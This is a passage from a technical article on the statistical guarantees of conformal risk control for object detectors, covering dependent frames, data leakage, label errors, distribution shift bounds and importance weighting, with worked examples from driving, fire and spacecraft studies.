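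$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\min_{\tau}\Big\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+2\beta(\tau)\Big\},$$

where β(τ) measures the dependence that remains across a gap of τ frames and is zero for independent frames. If frames more than 100 apart were practically independent, calibrating on 10,000 frames would cost at most about one percentage point of coverage. Barber and Pananjady also construct series that lose almost this much, up to a constant factor, so no much better bound is possible in general.

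This result does not apply to the ten drives, because frames from a foggy drive share the fog however far apart they are, and the eleventh drive starts a new series. The bound also concerns only average coverage. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* shows that under dependence, the coverage from a single calibration need not follow the usual Beta distribution. Average coverage can be close to the target while the coverage from single calibrations deviates from it much more than the formula for independent images implies.

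### Splitting by frame or by drive

Splitting the frames at random hides the problem. If an engineer shuffles the 10,000 frames, calibrates on half and tests on the other half, the halves are exchangeable by construction, so the test will usually confirm the miss limit, but only for other frames from the same ten drives. Calibrating on five drives and testing on the other five checks whether the limit holds on new drives, though only roughly, because five drives is a small sample.

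Sharing drives between training and calibration does more direct harm. A network finds objects more easily in scenes it saw in training, so the calibration losses are too low and the resulting threshold is too high.

In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), Babu, Pandey and colleagues measured how strongly such leakage affects a detector. They trained YOLOv7 on five sequences from Cirrus, a set of driving images from California, and tested it on two others with 1,790 images. Recall was 0.469. They then replaced some training images with copies of a random 10% of the test images, and repeated this ten times. Average recall rose to 0.563. When they copied all the test images, recall reached 0.800.

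At the first step, recall should have risen only to about 0.52 (0.9 × 0.469 + 0.1), even if the network had found every object in the copied tenth of the images. The larger rise suggests that the network also did better on the remaining frames, which came from the same two sequences. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) likewise reports that networks memorise near-identical images as well as exact copies.

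Splitting each recording by time removes only part of the overlap. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three ways of splitting video for a different task, separating an image into surface colour and lighting. One quality score was 17.65 dB with random frames, 17.28 dB with earlier frames for training and later ones for testing, and 16.16 dB with entirely separate scenes. The split by time removed only a quarter of the inflation because characters, materials and lighting persisted throughout a scene.

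Engineers know about data leakage but still run into it. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at a car manufacturer, and all six who worked directly on data or models had encountered leakage. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random. Another had found images of the same place, filmed in opposite directions, on both sides of a split. Interviewees recommended splitting by time and location, and one advised keeping a permanent evaluation set from places that the training data do not cover.

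### Choosing after looking

Even with independent calibration images, the guarantee can fail if engineers also use those images to choose a detector. Suppose ten equally good fire detectors make unrelated errors. An engineer calibrates each to a 5% miss limit on 999 images with fire or smoke, then keeps the one with the fewest false alarms. That detector will tend to be one whose threshold came out too high by chance. Each detector's true miss rate follows the Beta(50, 950) distribution, and the highest of ten such rates averages about 6.1%. Real detectors share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

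*Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) analyses the selection bias that arises when an engineer picks the model with the smallest prediction sets and calibrates it on the same data. Choosing the model on separate data avoids the bias but leaves fewer images for calibration. The paper gives methods that use the same held-out data for both steps and still have finite-sample guarantees.

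The error limit must not depend on the results either. An engineer might calibrate a fire alarm for a 1% miss limit, get too many false alarms and relax the limit to 5%. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that the ordinary guarantee no longer applies to a limit chosen this way. The engineer could instead choose the limit on a third, separate part of the data, or use a confidence band that holds for all thresholds at once. The simplest such band, from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, allows for an error of 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 images at 95% confidence. A threshold that missed 5% of the calibration images could then have a true miss rate of up to 8.9%, however the engineer chose it.

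The same problem arises when an engineer compares losses, matching rules or suppression thresholds on the calibration images. If the images are independent, the correction *D*(*m*, *n*) for non-monotone losses bounds how far the expected loss can exceed the measured loss. With five suppression thresholds, 100 confidence thresholds and 2,500 images, an engineer can choose freely among the 500 pairs and the expected miss fraction will be at most 4 percentage points above the measured value. This is a worst case, but it is large compared with a limit of 2% or 5%.

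The SeqCRC benchmark shows how hard it is to avoid all data reuse. Andéol and colleagues concede that calibrating on COCO's validation images may break their independence assumption, but argue that a labelled set untouched by training and model selection is often unavailable. The benchmark's users could also make the same mistake, because it highlights the best of hundreds of combinations. Anyone who adopts one of these should calibrate it on images that the benchmark did not use.

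### Software changes after calibration

Calibration applies to the whole path from the camera to the final boxes. Scores can change when engineers change the resizing method, compress images more heavily, convert the network to lower-precision arithmetic or update the camera's firmware. If a change lowers every score by 0.05, a threshold of 0.15 acts as 0.20 did before. In the worked example for CRC, this shift was enough to exceed the miss limit.

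Batch size alone can matter, as it did with the rescaling error in the SeqCRC code. A team that calibrated with misplaced boxes and later corrected the code would have margins larger than necessary, while introducing such an error after calibration would leave the margins too small.

Engineers can detect such changes by keeping the calibration images and running them through each new version. If any score or box differs, they should recalibrate. They can reuse the same images as long as they did not use them to train the new version or to choose which version to adopt. Changes inside the camera are harder to check, because stored images do not pass through it again.

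### Objects missing from the labels

A guarantee limits errors measured against the labels. If annotators overlook a pedestrian, calibration does not count a miss when the detector also overlooks that person, and it counts a false alarm when the detector finds them.

Suppose annotators miss 10% of all pedestrians, mostly distant or half-hidden ones. The detector misses 5% of the labelled pedestrians and half of the unlabelled ones. Its true miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, although its miss rate on the calibration labels is 5%. If it missed all the unlabelled pedestrians, the true rate would be 14.5%.

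Testing on more images of the same kind would not reveal objects missing from the annotations. If the same annotators label the calibration and test images in the same way, the two sets remain exchangeable and the test results will be consistent with the guarantee. An independent second annotation of a random sample can help estimate how many objects are missing, but the estimate will probably be too low because people tend to overlook the same difficult objects. A second type of sensor, such as lidar, can detect some of these.

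Datasets can also contain surplus labels, such as COCO's boxes around whole groups of objects. In one test image, the detector found two zebras and then added a third box around both, which Andéol and colleagues attribute to such labels in its training data. Surplus labels mostly make the calibration more cautious, but objects that annotators overlooked are more dangerous because they make the measured miss fraction too low.

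### What an average can hide

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantees are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over all scenes and not necessarily for each type of scene. Suppose a detector misses 32% of the objects in night scenes, which make up a tenth of all scenes, and 2% in the rest. Its average miss fraction is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, so it meets a limit of 5%. For someone who drives only at night, it would still miss 32% of the objects.

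A conditional guarantee would apply to each input separately. For a prediction set *C*(*x*), it would require

$$P\big(Y \in C(x) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Lee and colleagues cite proofs that no useful method can achieve this for every distribution in which each individual input has probability zero. For numerical predictions, the prediction interval would have to be infinitely long.

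This is because the calibration data contain almost no information about any one input. If a kind of scene occurs once in a million images, a calibration set of 10,000 images has at most a 1% chance of containing it. The data look almost the same whether the detector always succeeds in such scenes or always fails, so a method that must be valid in both cases has to allow for failure. Every new image belongs to some kind this rare. Digital images could in principle repeat exactly, but in practice they do not.

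A supplier therefore cannot use calibration data alone to guarantee that a detector has at least a 95% chance of finding the pedestrian in each image. That guarantee needs a further assumption, for example that the error rate changes little between similar images. Without one, the best available guarantees cover groups of images or weighted averages.

Several independent labels for the same input allow a guarantee in between. Lee and colleagues use these labels to limit the average square of the error rate, which gives more weight to inputs with very high error rates. A hospital might use this method if several radiologists read each scan, but a typical driving dataset has only one set of labels per image.

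### Calibrating known groups separately

If the important groups are known in advance, an engineer can run CRC separately in each. For example, separate thresholds for day, night and fog keep the expected miss fraction at or below α in each group. The study of YOLOv8x in bad weather obtained its separate thresholds this way.

Every group then needs a full calibration set. For ten groups and a limit of 5%, the minimum is 190 images, or 19 per group, but 1,000 images per group would take 10,000. If fog appears in 1% of images, an engineer would have to label about 1,900 random images to expect 19 with fog, so searching for foggy images is usually less work. Group sizes must also count independent units. If only one of ten drives took place in fog, then *n* = 1 for fog, and even a perfect result cannot support a limit below 1/2.

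The system must also be able to assign each image to a group without using the true labels. It can use the time of day or an estimate of fog from the image, but it can't select a special threshold for images with a hidden pedestrian. If a classifier identifies the foggy images, the guarantee covers the images classified as foggy, and foggy images that the classifier misses get a different threshold.

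Overlapping groups multiply the amount of data needed. Light, rain and road type, with two values each, make eight combinations, and some may have very few images.

### Thresholds that vary from image to image

Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, replace the single calibrated threshold with a function of the image. Their guarantee covers a chosen class of weightings. For every non-negative weighting *w* in the class, it requires

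$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(X)\,(L-\alpha)\big] \le 0,$$

so the weighted average of the loss *L* is at most α. The meaning depends on the class:

- A constant weight gives ordinary CRC.
- Weights of 1 inside a group and 0 outside limit the loss in that group. The groups may overlap, so night and rain can each have a guarantee without separate calibration for rainy nights.
- Weights built from a network's internal features limit the loss for every reweighting of the images that a linear combination of those features can express.

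The threshold function comes from the same class as the weights. For a loss between 0 and 1 that varies continuously, the method fits the function so that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,(L_i-\alpha) + w(X_{n+1})\,(1-\alpha) = 0$$

for every *w* in the class. The last term assumes the worst possible loss for the new image, as in CRC. With a constant weight of 1, the equation becomes $(\sum L_i + 1)/(n+1) = \alpha$, which is the CRC rule when its limit is met exactly.

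Blot and colleagues find suitable features by training a second network to predict the highest threshold at which an image's loss is still below α. They remove the network's last layer, use the output of the remaining layers as features, and fit the threshold function to the calibration images.

They tested the method on segmentation with a recall target of 90%. Over 100 random splits of 798 polyp images, recall averaged 90.6% and precision rose by six points. On fire images, with 3,432 for calibration and 6,865 for testing, precision rose from 36.3% with CRC to 40.3%. The method gains precision because it can use higher thresholds on easy images, whereas CRC uses one threshold for all images, set low enough for the hard ones.

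These results are weaker evidence for the conditional guarantee. Average recall on the fire pictures was 89.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over 100 splits. The shortfall is small but hard to attribute to chance, so the fitted function may not have met the theorem's conditions exactly. For the polyps, the method used 1,024 features with fewer than 798 calibration images. Without some restraint on the fit, this resembles calibrating more groups than there are images. The theorem allows a penalty to restrain the fit, but the penalty adds a term to the risk limit.

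The thresholds adapted to difficulty. On the polyp images, the correlation between an image's recall at a fixed threshold and its adaptive threshold was 0.41. This doesn't show that recall reached 90% for each kind of polyp. A simulation with numerical data came closer to testing that. Its coverage was between 88.6% and 91.3% in each automatically chosen group, against a target of 90%.

A detector's miss fraction is monotone in the confidence threshold, so the method should carry over from pixels to boxes. The guarantee would still cover only differences that the features capture. If the features do not distinguish children from adults, the detector can miss a far larger fraction of children than the limit allows, even when every weighted average in the class stays below the limit.

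## How badly can a guarantee fail when conditions change?

A calibration guarantee applies to new images from the same source as the calibration images. When fog sets in or an engineer fits a new camera, the deployment images come from a different source, and the expected miss fraction can exceed its limit. How far it exceeds the limit depends on what has changed and how the detector responds.

### What can change

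Distribution shift can affect the images, the objects in them, or the relation between the two. Statisticians call a change in the images alone covariate shift. Fog, darkness and a new lens are typical causes. A pedestrian in fog would still get the same label, but the lower contrast makes the network give the box a lower score, and a threshold set on clear days may then discard it.

Label shift is a change in how often different objects appear, while each kind of object looks the same as before. For example, Sandireddy's fire alarm, calibrated to a 5% miss limit with YOLOv8n, missed 8.2% of images with smoke alone but only 0.4% of those with both fire and smoke. Suppose the same camera and detector are moved to a forest site where 90% of images with fire or smoke show only smoke and 10% show both. The miss rate would be 0.9 × 8.2% + 0.1 × 0.4%, or about 7.4%, which is above the 5% limit.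 *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates the same effect by resampling an ordinary test set to change its class proportions, which alone was enough to break the coverage guarantee.

Concept shift means that the correct labels for a given image change. In the lung-nodule study, the same detector at the same threshold found about 91% of the nodules that all four radiologists had marked, but only 71% of those that at least one had marked. A hospital that calibrates on the stricter definition and then judges the system by the looser one will see many more misses, even on identical scans.

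Real changes usually combine several of these. Nightfall darkens the images and empties the pavements, and it probably also makes annotators overlook more people.

### How far the expected loss can rise

Let *P* be the distribution of the calibration images with their labels, and *Q* the distribution in deployment. Total variation distance measures how different they are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same event:

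$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same image.

Take any function *f* of a labelled image with values between 0 and *B*, and write *p* and *q* for the two densities. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P[f] = \int f\,(q-p) \;\le\; B\int_{q>p}(q-p) = B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because images with *q* < *p* contribute at most zero, and *f* is at most *B* on the rest. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) proves a similar lemma and bases its guarantee on it.

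To apply the inequality to a calibrated detector, suppose the new image is independent of the calibration images. For any particular calibration set, the threshold $\hat\lambda$ is then a fixed number, and the loss at that threshold is a function *f* as above. Its mean under *Q* exceeds its mean under *P* by at most *B* · TV. Averaging over calibration sets and using the guarantee of conformal risk control (CRC) under *P* gives

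$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \;\le\; \alpha + B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If α = 0.1, the loss is the miss fraction (so *B* = 1) and the total variation (TV) distance is 0.3, the expected miss fraction under *Q* is at most 0.4. The same step works for a high-probability guarantee, because whenever the detector's risk under *P* is at most α, its risk under *Q* is at most α + *B* · TV.

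The average miss fraction can reach the bound of 0.4, but only if the shift replaces 30% of the images, all ones in which the detector misses nothing, with images in which it misses everything. A milder shift can have the same distance. Suppose 10% of the calibration images and 40% of the deployment images show fog, and nothing else changes. If the detector misses 28% of the objects in fog and 8% otherwise, its average miss fraction is 0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 8% = 10% in calibration and 0.4 × 28% + 0.6 × 8% = 16% in deployment. The increase is the distance multiplied by the difference between the two miss fractions, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

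Published bounds are looser because they also cover cases where each calibration image comes from a different distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues add up the distances between the new image and every calibration image. With 499 calibration images, each at a distance of 0.3, their bound on the miss fraction is about 150, which is uninformative because the fraction cannot exceed 1. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) averages the distances instead. For independent data, its bound on the loss of coverage is about twice this average, or 0.6 in this example.

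### Distance between images and distance between losses

For raw images, even the tighter bound is uninformative. Suppose a new camera has one dead pixel that is always black, while the same pixel is almost never black in the calibration images. The event "this pixel is black" then has probability 1 under *Q* and nearly 0 under *P*, so the total variation distance is close to 1 and the bound on the miss fraction exceeds 1. Yet the dead pixel would hardly affect the detector. Any two cameras differ in noise, sharpness or colour in ways that separate their images almost perfectly, whether or not the differences affect detection.

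The guarantee depends on the images only through their losses, so the distance between the two distributions of losses is enough to bound how badly it can fail. This distance is never larger than the distance between the two distributions of images, because different images can have the same loss. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* makes this point about its own bound and notes that the version for raw data can be much looser.

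A still smaller distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is sufficient. It is the largest difference, over all values, between two distributions' shares of losses at or below that value. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) bounds the loss of coverage by distances of this type between scores. Suppose one version of a detector's software rounds scores to even thousandths and the next rounds them to odd thousandths. No score occurs in both versions, so the total variation distance is 1. But the scores have moved by only 0.001, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is tiny, and the miss rate barely changes.

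Computing a loss requires labels, so an engineer who wants the distance between losses in clear weather and in fog has to label images taken in fog. With those labels, the engineer can measure the miss fraction in fog directly and no longer needs the bound. For a yes-or-no loss at a fixed threshold, the total variation distance between the losses is exactly the difference between the miss rates, so the two calculations are the same. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical use of such corrected guarantees in conformal prediction debatable. The bound is still useful for understanding what matters in a shift, but engineers can't use it to certify a detector for unlabelled conditions.

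It also leaves open whether a change in conditions will raise or lower the miss rate. A detector calibrated in fog and used on clear days, for example, would probably miss fewer objects than its limit allows and raise more false alarms than necessary.

### A detector in fog and at night

Taylor and colleagues measured the effect of weather on a calibrated confidence threshold. They ran a frozen YOLOv8x detector, trained on COCO's everyday photographs, on traffic images from two collections. They used 889 images from DAWN: 256 in fog, 187 in rain, 243 in sandstorms and 203 in snow. They also used road images from the much larger BDD100K, grouped by weather and time of day. The limit on the miss fraction was 20%. They randomly split the images into calibration and test halves 200 times, keeping near-duplicates in the same half.

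| Test images | Images used to set the threshold | Miss fraction | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | all four kinds of weather together | 25.1% | not given |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | the same kind | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | clear days | 28–36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | the same night condition | within the limit | 43–117 |

Foggy images made up 29% of the pool that set the global threshold, so fog was not an unfamiliar condition. The guarantee limited the average miss fraction over all four kinds of weather, and fog was harder than average. The miss fraction in fog exceeded 20% in 98% of the splits. A car that drives into a fog bank can stay in it for many minutes, and during that time the deployment distribution is fog alone, even if the yearly mix of weather matches the calibration set exactly.

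The total-variation bound is too loose to be much help here. If the pool had the same proportions as the collection, its distance from fog alone is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, and the bound on the miss fraction is 0.91. The measured miss fraction was 0.251. The distance between clear days and nights is practically 1, so the bound is above 1, while the detector exceeded its limit by 8 to 16 percentage points. That is far from the worst case, but at the upper end the detector missed 36% of objects, nearly twice the 20% limit.

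Setting a separate threshold for each condition, a form of group-wise calibration, brought the miss rate back within the limit in every condition. On DAWN this produced fairly few false alarms, but at night it produced between 43 and 117 per image, too many for any braking system to use. The night-time count is so high partly because 11–18% of objects had no matching box at any threshold. At 18%, the detector can miss only another 2% of objects before reaching the limit, so the threshold has to fall until nearly every proposed box passes.

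Taylor and colleagues also compared the two approaches by a weighted total of errors, counting each missed object as equivalent to a fixed number of false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each weather condition gave a total between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold. Lower thresholds reduced misses but added false alarms, and under this weighting the two effects roughly cancelled out, so adjusting the threshold did not make up for the weather's effect on the detector.

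The study reports these results in a few sentences, as the baseline for another method, and gives ranges instead of a value for each condition. Half of DAWN's rain images is only about 93 images, and all 200 splits reuse the same 889 images. The 98% therefore measures how consistently the threshold failed on these 256 foggy images, not confidence about fog in general. Calibration and test images in each condition came from the same collection, so the study did not test the separate thresholds on a new camera or an unfamiliar fog bank.

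They also need to know the weather while the car is driving. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from the camera image, but their estimators did not isolate fog. Finally, the detector had not been trained on driving data, and one trained on night-time roads might lose much less.

### Box intervals on unfamiliar roads

The coverage of box positions seems at first to hold up much better under a shift. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* puts an interval around each edge of a box, with an error limit of 10% per edge. The intervals have either a fixed width or a width scaled to the network's estimate of its uncertainty. One detector was trained and tested on KITTI, a dataset of German road scenes. Another was trained on BDD100K and tested both there and on CODA, a dataset of unusual road situations.

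| Test images | Training images | Boxes | Coverage, fixed width | Coverage, scaled width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 1,589 | 75% | 71–72% |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 37,189 | 74% | 71–72% |
| CODA | BDD100K | 4,931 | 72% | 69–70% |

All these figures are above the guaranteed level. With the miss rate limited to 10% for each of the four edges, the Bonferroni bound guarantees only that at least 60% of boxes have all four edges inside their intervals.

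The paper describes CODA as a test under distribution shift, but the shift was between training and calibration. For each collection, the paper used a random 80% of the boxes to set the interval widths and the other 20% to test them. CODA's intervals were therefore calibrated on CODA, and the random split made the calibration and test data exchangeable. The result confirms that a detector can be calibrated for roads it was not trained on. It does not show how intervals calibrated on BDD100K would perform on CODA, which is the situation a car faces when it meets an unusual scene.

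The change of roads made the intervals less useful. Some boxes that fit their objects poorly before calibration enclosed the whole object after being widened. This happened less often on CODA than on the other two collections.

### Calibrated on simulations, used on real images

Two studies from November 2026 calibrated on one kind of image and tested on another. Both estimate a satellite's position and orientation from a single picture, a task related to object detection. Almost no labelled pictures from orbit exist, so engineers train and calibrate on computer-generated ones. The test images in both come from SPEED+, a benchmark with real photographs of a model satellite under diffuse light ("lightbox") and under a harsh lamp that imitates the sun ("sunlamp").

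*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) uses synthetic images to calibrate regions that should contain the true pose with a chosen probability. On real images, coverage falls well below that level. The paper's score multiplies the network's error by its confidence, so it is largest when the network is confidently wrong. The errors grow on real images, and if the confidence does not fall to match, the scores exceed those typical of the synthetic images and the calibrated regions are too small.

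Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, used a deliberately simple network to measure how much coverage can be lost. Regions calibrated to cover 90% of rotation errors on 1,000 synthetic images covered 21–38% under diffuse light and 9–15% under the lamp. The least accurate networks avoided this loss only because their regions spanned about half of all possible orientations, which is too large to be useful.

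Improving a network's accuracy on the calibration images can make the guarantee fail more badly when conditions change. In Dolgov's study, retraining the last stage of the network reduced the average rotation error on the synthetic calibration images from about 1.03 to 0.32 radians, so calibration produced much narrower regions. The error on sunlamp images fell only from 1.99 to 1.53 radians, so the regions shrank much more than the errors they needed to cover.

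### False detections at a distance and in rain

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested a limit on false detections instead of misses. Their detector finds cars in point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It combines several separately trained networks and rejects detections on which they disagree too much or are too unsure. They set the rejection threshold with *Learn then Test*, so that the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones stayed below a limit. They then used the same threshold on data from different conditions, transferring it in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the KITTI and nuScenes collections, each of which had its own detector.

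In an analysis that treated each frame as independent, the threshold broke its limit after transfers to far distances, to rain and between the two detectors. Transferred thresholds that stayed within the limit rejected most of the correct detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors, so a threshold can meet this kind of limit by accepting almost nothing.

But frames from one recording are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, neither collection was large enough to show that the target limits were met, and no transfer clearly failed. The frame-based failures are therefore a warning, but we cannot tell from these data how general they are.

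The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well the uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections, did not decrease in rain, so it did not reveal the problem. As an invented example, suppose the threshold always accepts 90% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones. With 100 correct and 20 wrong detections, it accepts 90 and 2, so about 2% of the accepted ones are wrong. If rain changes the numbers to 50 correct and 60 wrong, it accepts 45 and 6, and the share rises to about 12%. The share rises because more of the detections are wrong to begin with, even though the uncertainty separates them as well as before.

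### Why misses leave no trace

When a detector misses the only pedestrian in view, its output is the same as for an empty road. Taylor and colleagues note that a miss therefore leaves no trace at run time.

Counting boxes does not solve this. If a detector keeps an average of four boxes per image on clear days and three in fog, there may be fewer cars on the road, or the detector may be missing a quarter of them.

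The average confidence score of the boxes a detector keeps can rise as the detector gets worse. Suppose four pedestrians have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.25 on a clear day, and the threshold is 0.2. In fog, the first two scores drop to 0.85 and 0.7, and the other two fall below the threshold. The average score of the kept boxes rises from 0.56 to 0.78 because it no longer includes the two low-scoring boxes.

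Some conformal methods give a partial warning. In the spacecraft study by Chenni and colleagues, the regions for different parts of the satellite sometimes contradict one another, so no pose fits them all and the operator can see that the estimate should not be trusted. Many failures on real images gave no such sign. In the worst reported case, 43.5% of the test images had a plausible set of poses that excluded the true one.

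The calibrated threshold and its documented limit stay the same when the fog arrives. Detecting that the miss fraction has risen from 20% to 25% would require labels, and the system has none while it is operating, as Dolgov points out for a spacecraft in orbit.

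## Which methods keep a guarantee when conditions change?

Exchangeability is a convenient assumption because it requires no knowledge of the images themselves. When deployment conditions differ from calibration conditions, a guarantee requires other information, such as the new mix of conditions, a limit on how much conditions could have changed, or labels that keep arriving while the system runs. Methods exist for each case, but a detector on the road often lacks this information when it is most needed.

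### Reweighting the calibration images

Suppose fog is rare in the calibration images but common in deployment. Importance weighting corrects for this by making each foggy calibration image count for more. With *p* and *q* again for the densities of the calibration distribution *P* and the deployment distribution *Q*, the weight of an image *x* is

$$w(x) = \frac{dQ}{dP}(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

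An image that is four times as common in deployment as in calibration has a weight of 4. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal prediction with these weights, and Angelopoulos and colleagues did the same for conformal risk control (CRC). For a new image *x*, the weighted CRC rule picks

$$\hat\lambda(x) = \min\left\{\lambda : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)\,L_i(\lambda) + w(x)\,B}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

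With equal weights, this is the ordinary CRC rule. Otherwise the correction depends on the new image's weight, so the threshold can differ from image to image.

The expected loss in deployment is then at most α, with no extra term. The proof for ordinary CRC relies on each of the *n* + 1 images being equally likely to be the new one. After a shift, an image's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight, so the weighted mean loss replaces the plain mean. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

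In return, the method assumes pure covariate shift, with no change in how images are labelled, and correct weights.

In the earlier fog example, the share of foggy images rose from 10% in calibration to 40% in deployment. Take 500 calibration images, 50 of them foggy. If foggy images look alike in both places, each has a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each clear image has a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. With that example's miss fractions, 28% in fog and 8% otherwise, the plain mean is 10%, but the weighted mean is

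$$\frac{50 \times 4 \times 0.28 + 450 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.08}{500} = 0.16,$$

which is the true average in deployment. For α = 0.1, the rule therefore lowers the threshold until the weighted mean is at most 0.093 for a foggy image or 0.099 for a clear one.

The guarantee still averages over fog and clear weather, so the detector can miss more than 10% of objects in fog. A guarantee for a car inside a fog bank requires a *Q* that consists only of fog. Clear images then have zero weight, so weighting is the same as calibrating on the 50 foggy images alone.

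Unequal weights make the calibration set effectively smaller. A common measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 40% fog, the weights add up to 500 and their squares add up to 1,000, so the 500 images have an effective sample size of 500²/1,000 = 250. The table repeats the calculation for other mixes.

| Fog in deployment | Weight of a foggy image | Weight of a clear image | Effective sample size |
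|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.67 | 250 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.11 | 62 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with five input features each. They created a shift by drawing test points with certain feature values more often. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 82.2% of the shifted test points, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more between splits with weighting, which reduces the effective size of the calibration sample. Unweighted calibration on a sample of that reduced size, tested without a shift, varied by almost exactly as much, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

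### When the calibration images contain no fog

The weights are defined only if every kind of image in deployment could also have occurred in calibration. If the calibration source never produces foggy images, *p*(*x*) is zero for a foggy image and the ratio is infinite.

A calibration set with very little fog is nearly as bad as one with none. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that in weighted conformal prediction, the score threshold becomes infinite exactly when the calibration examples together hold less than 1 − α of the total weight. For CRC with losses up to 1, no threshold can pass if the new image's share of the weight exceeds α. With five foggy images among 500 and a car driving only in fog, the new image holds 100/600 of the weight, so no limit below 1/6 is possible. With no foggy images, the new image holds all the weight, and the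 system has to hand every foggy image to a person.

Estimated weights can hide this failure. The usual estimate needs only unlabelled deployment images. An engineer trains a classifier to distinguish deployment images from calibration images and uses the odds $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$ as the weight, where $\hat p$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an image comes from deployment. In the aerofoil study, weights estimated this way gave 91.0% coverage. But even with only five features, one of the two classifiers sometimes output $\hat p = 1$, which made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues clipped its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

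Clipped weights are always finite, so the rule can return a threshold for foggy images even if the calibration set contained none, but the theorem doesn't cover that threshold. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) studies clipping for very large ratios, and it also assumes that every kind of deployment image can occur in calibration.

The estimate is much harder for photographs. Because images from two cameras are easy to tell apart, nearly all the weight may fall on a few unusual calibration images. Tibshirani and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of two high-dimensional densities is difficult to estimate, and suggest using a simple variable, such as the weather, if the shift changes only how often each of its values occurs. The weight is then a ratio of two frequencies, as in the fog example. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown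 Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) also weights calibration data by domain when the mix of known domains changes. When the mix of labels changes, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends weighting the calibration set to match a mix known in advance, for example from past patient records.

Another way to avoid raw images is to estimate the weights from the model's scores. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Meghrazi and Li, 2026) studies a method that fixes the size of the prediction set and estimates its error rate. Weights based on scores gave consistently better estimates than weights based on a network's internal features. A classifier that was better at telling the two data sources apart sometimes gave a worse estimate.

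For a detector, the natural version would use the list of box scores in each image. This works only if images with the same list of scores have the same average loss in calibration and deployment. Fog breaks that condition because an image with no high-scoring boxes usually shows an empty road on a clear day, but in fog it may show a pedestrian the detector missed.

*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* gives a high-probability guarantee by applying importance weights to the calibration losses in *Learn then Test*, and tests the method on simulated fraud and on image classification. No published work seems to use importance weights to set a detector's confidence threshold or box margins. The 2026 study *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* leaves weighted conformal prediction to future work.

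### Less weight for older images

Importance weights require a density ratio. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* instead lets the engineer choose any fixed weights between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, with lower weights for calibration images that are probably less relevant. The new image has a weight of 1, and the rule otherwise has the same form as before. If losses lie between 0 and *B*, the guarantee is

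$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha + B\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the original sequence of images and the sequence with image *i* and the new image swapped. No assumption about the images is necessary, but the extra term is usually unknown. It is small only if the images with large weights are close in distribution to the new one.

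For images that arrive over time, a common choice is to give an image *k* steps old a weight of $0.99^k$. Suppose the images are independent and their distribution drifts so slowly that the distance between two images *k* steps apart is at most 0.0001*k*. Then $d_i$ is at most twice that. For 1,000 images and *B* = 1, the extra term is at most 0.1 with equal weights and about 0.02 with the decaying weights.

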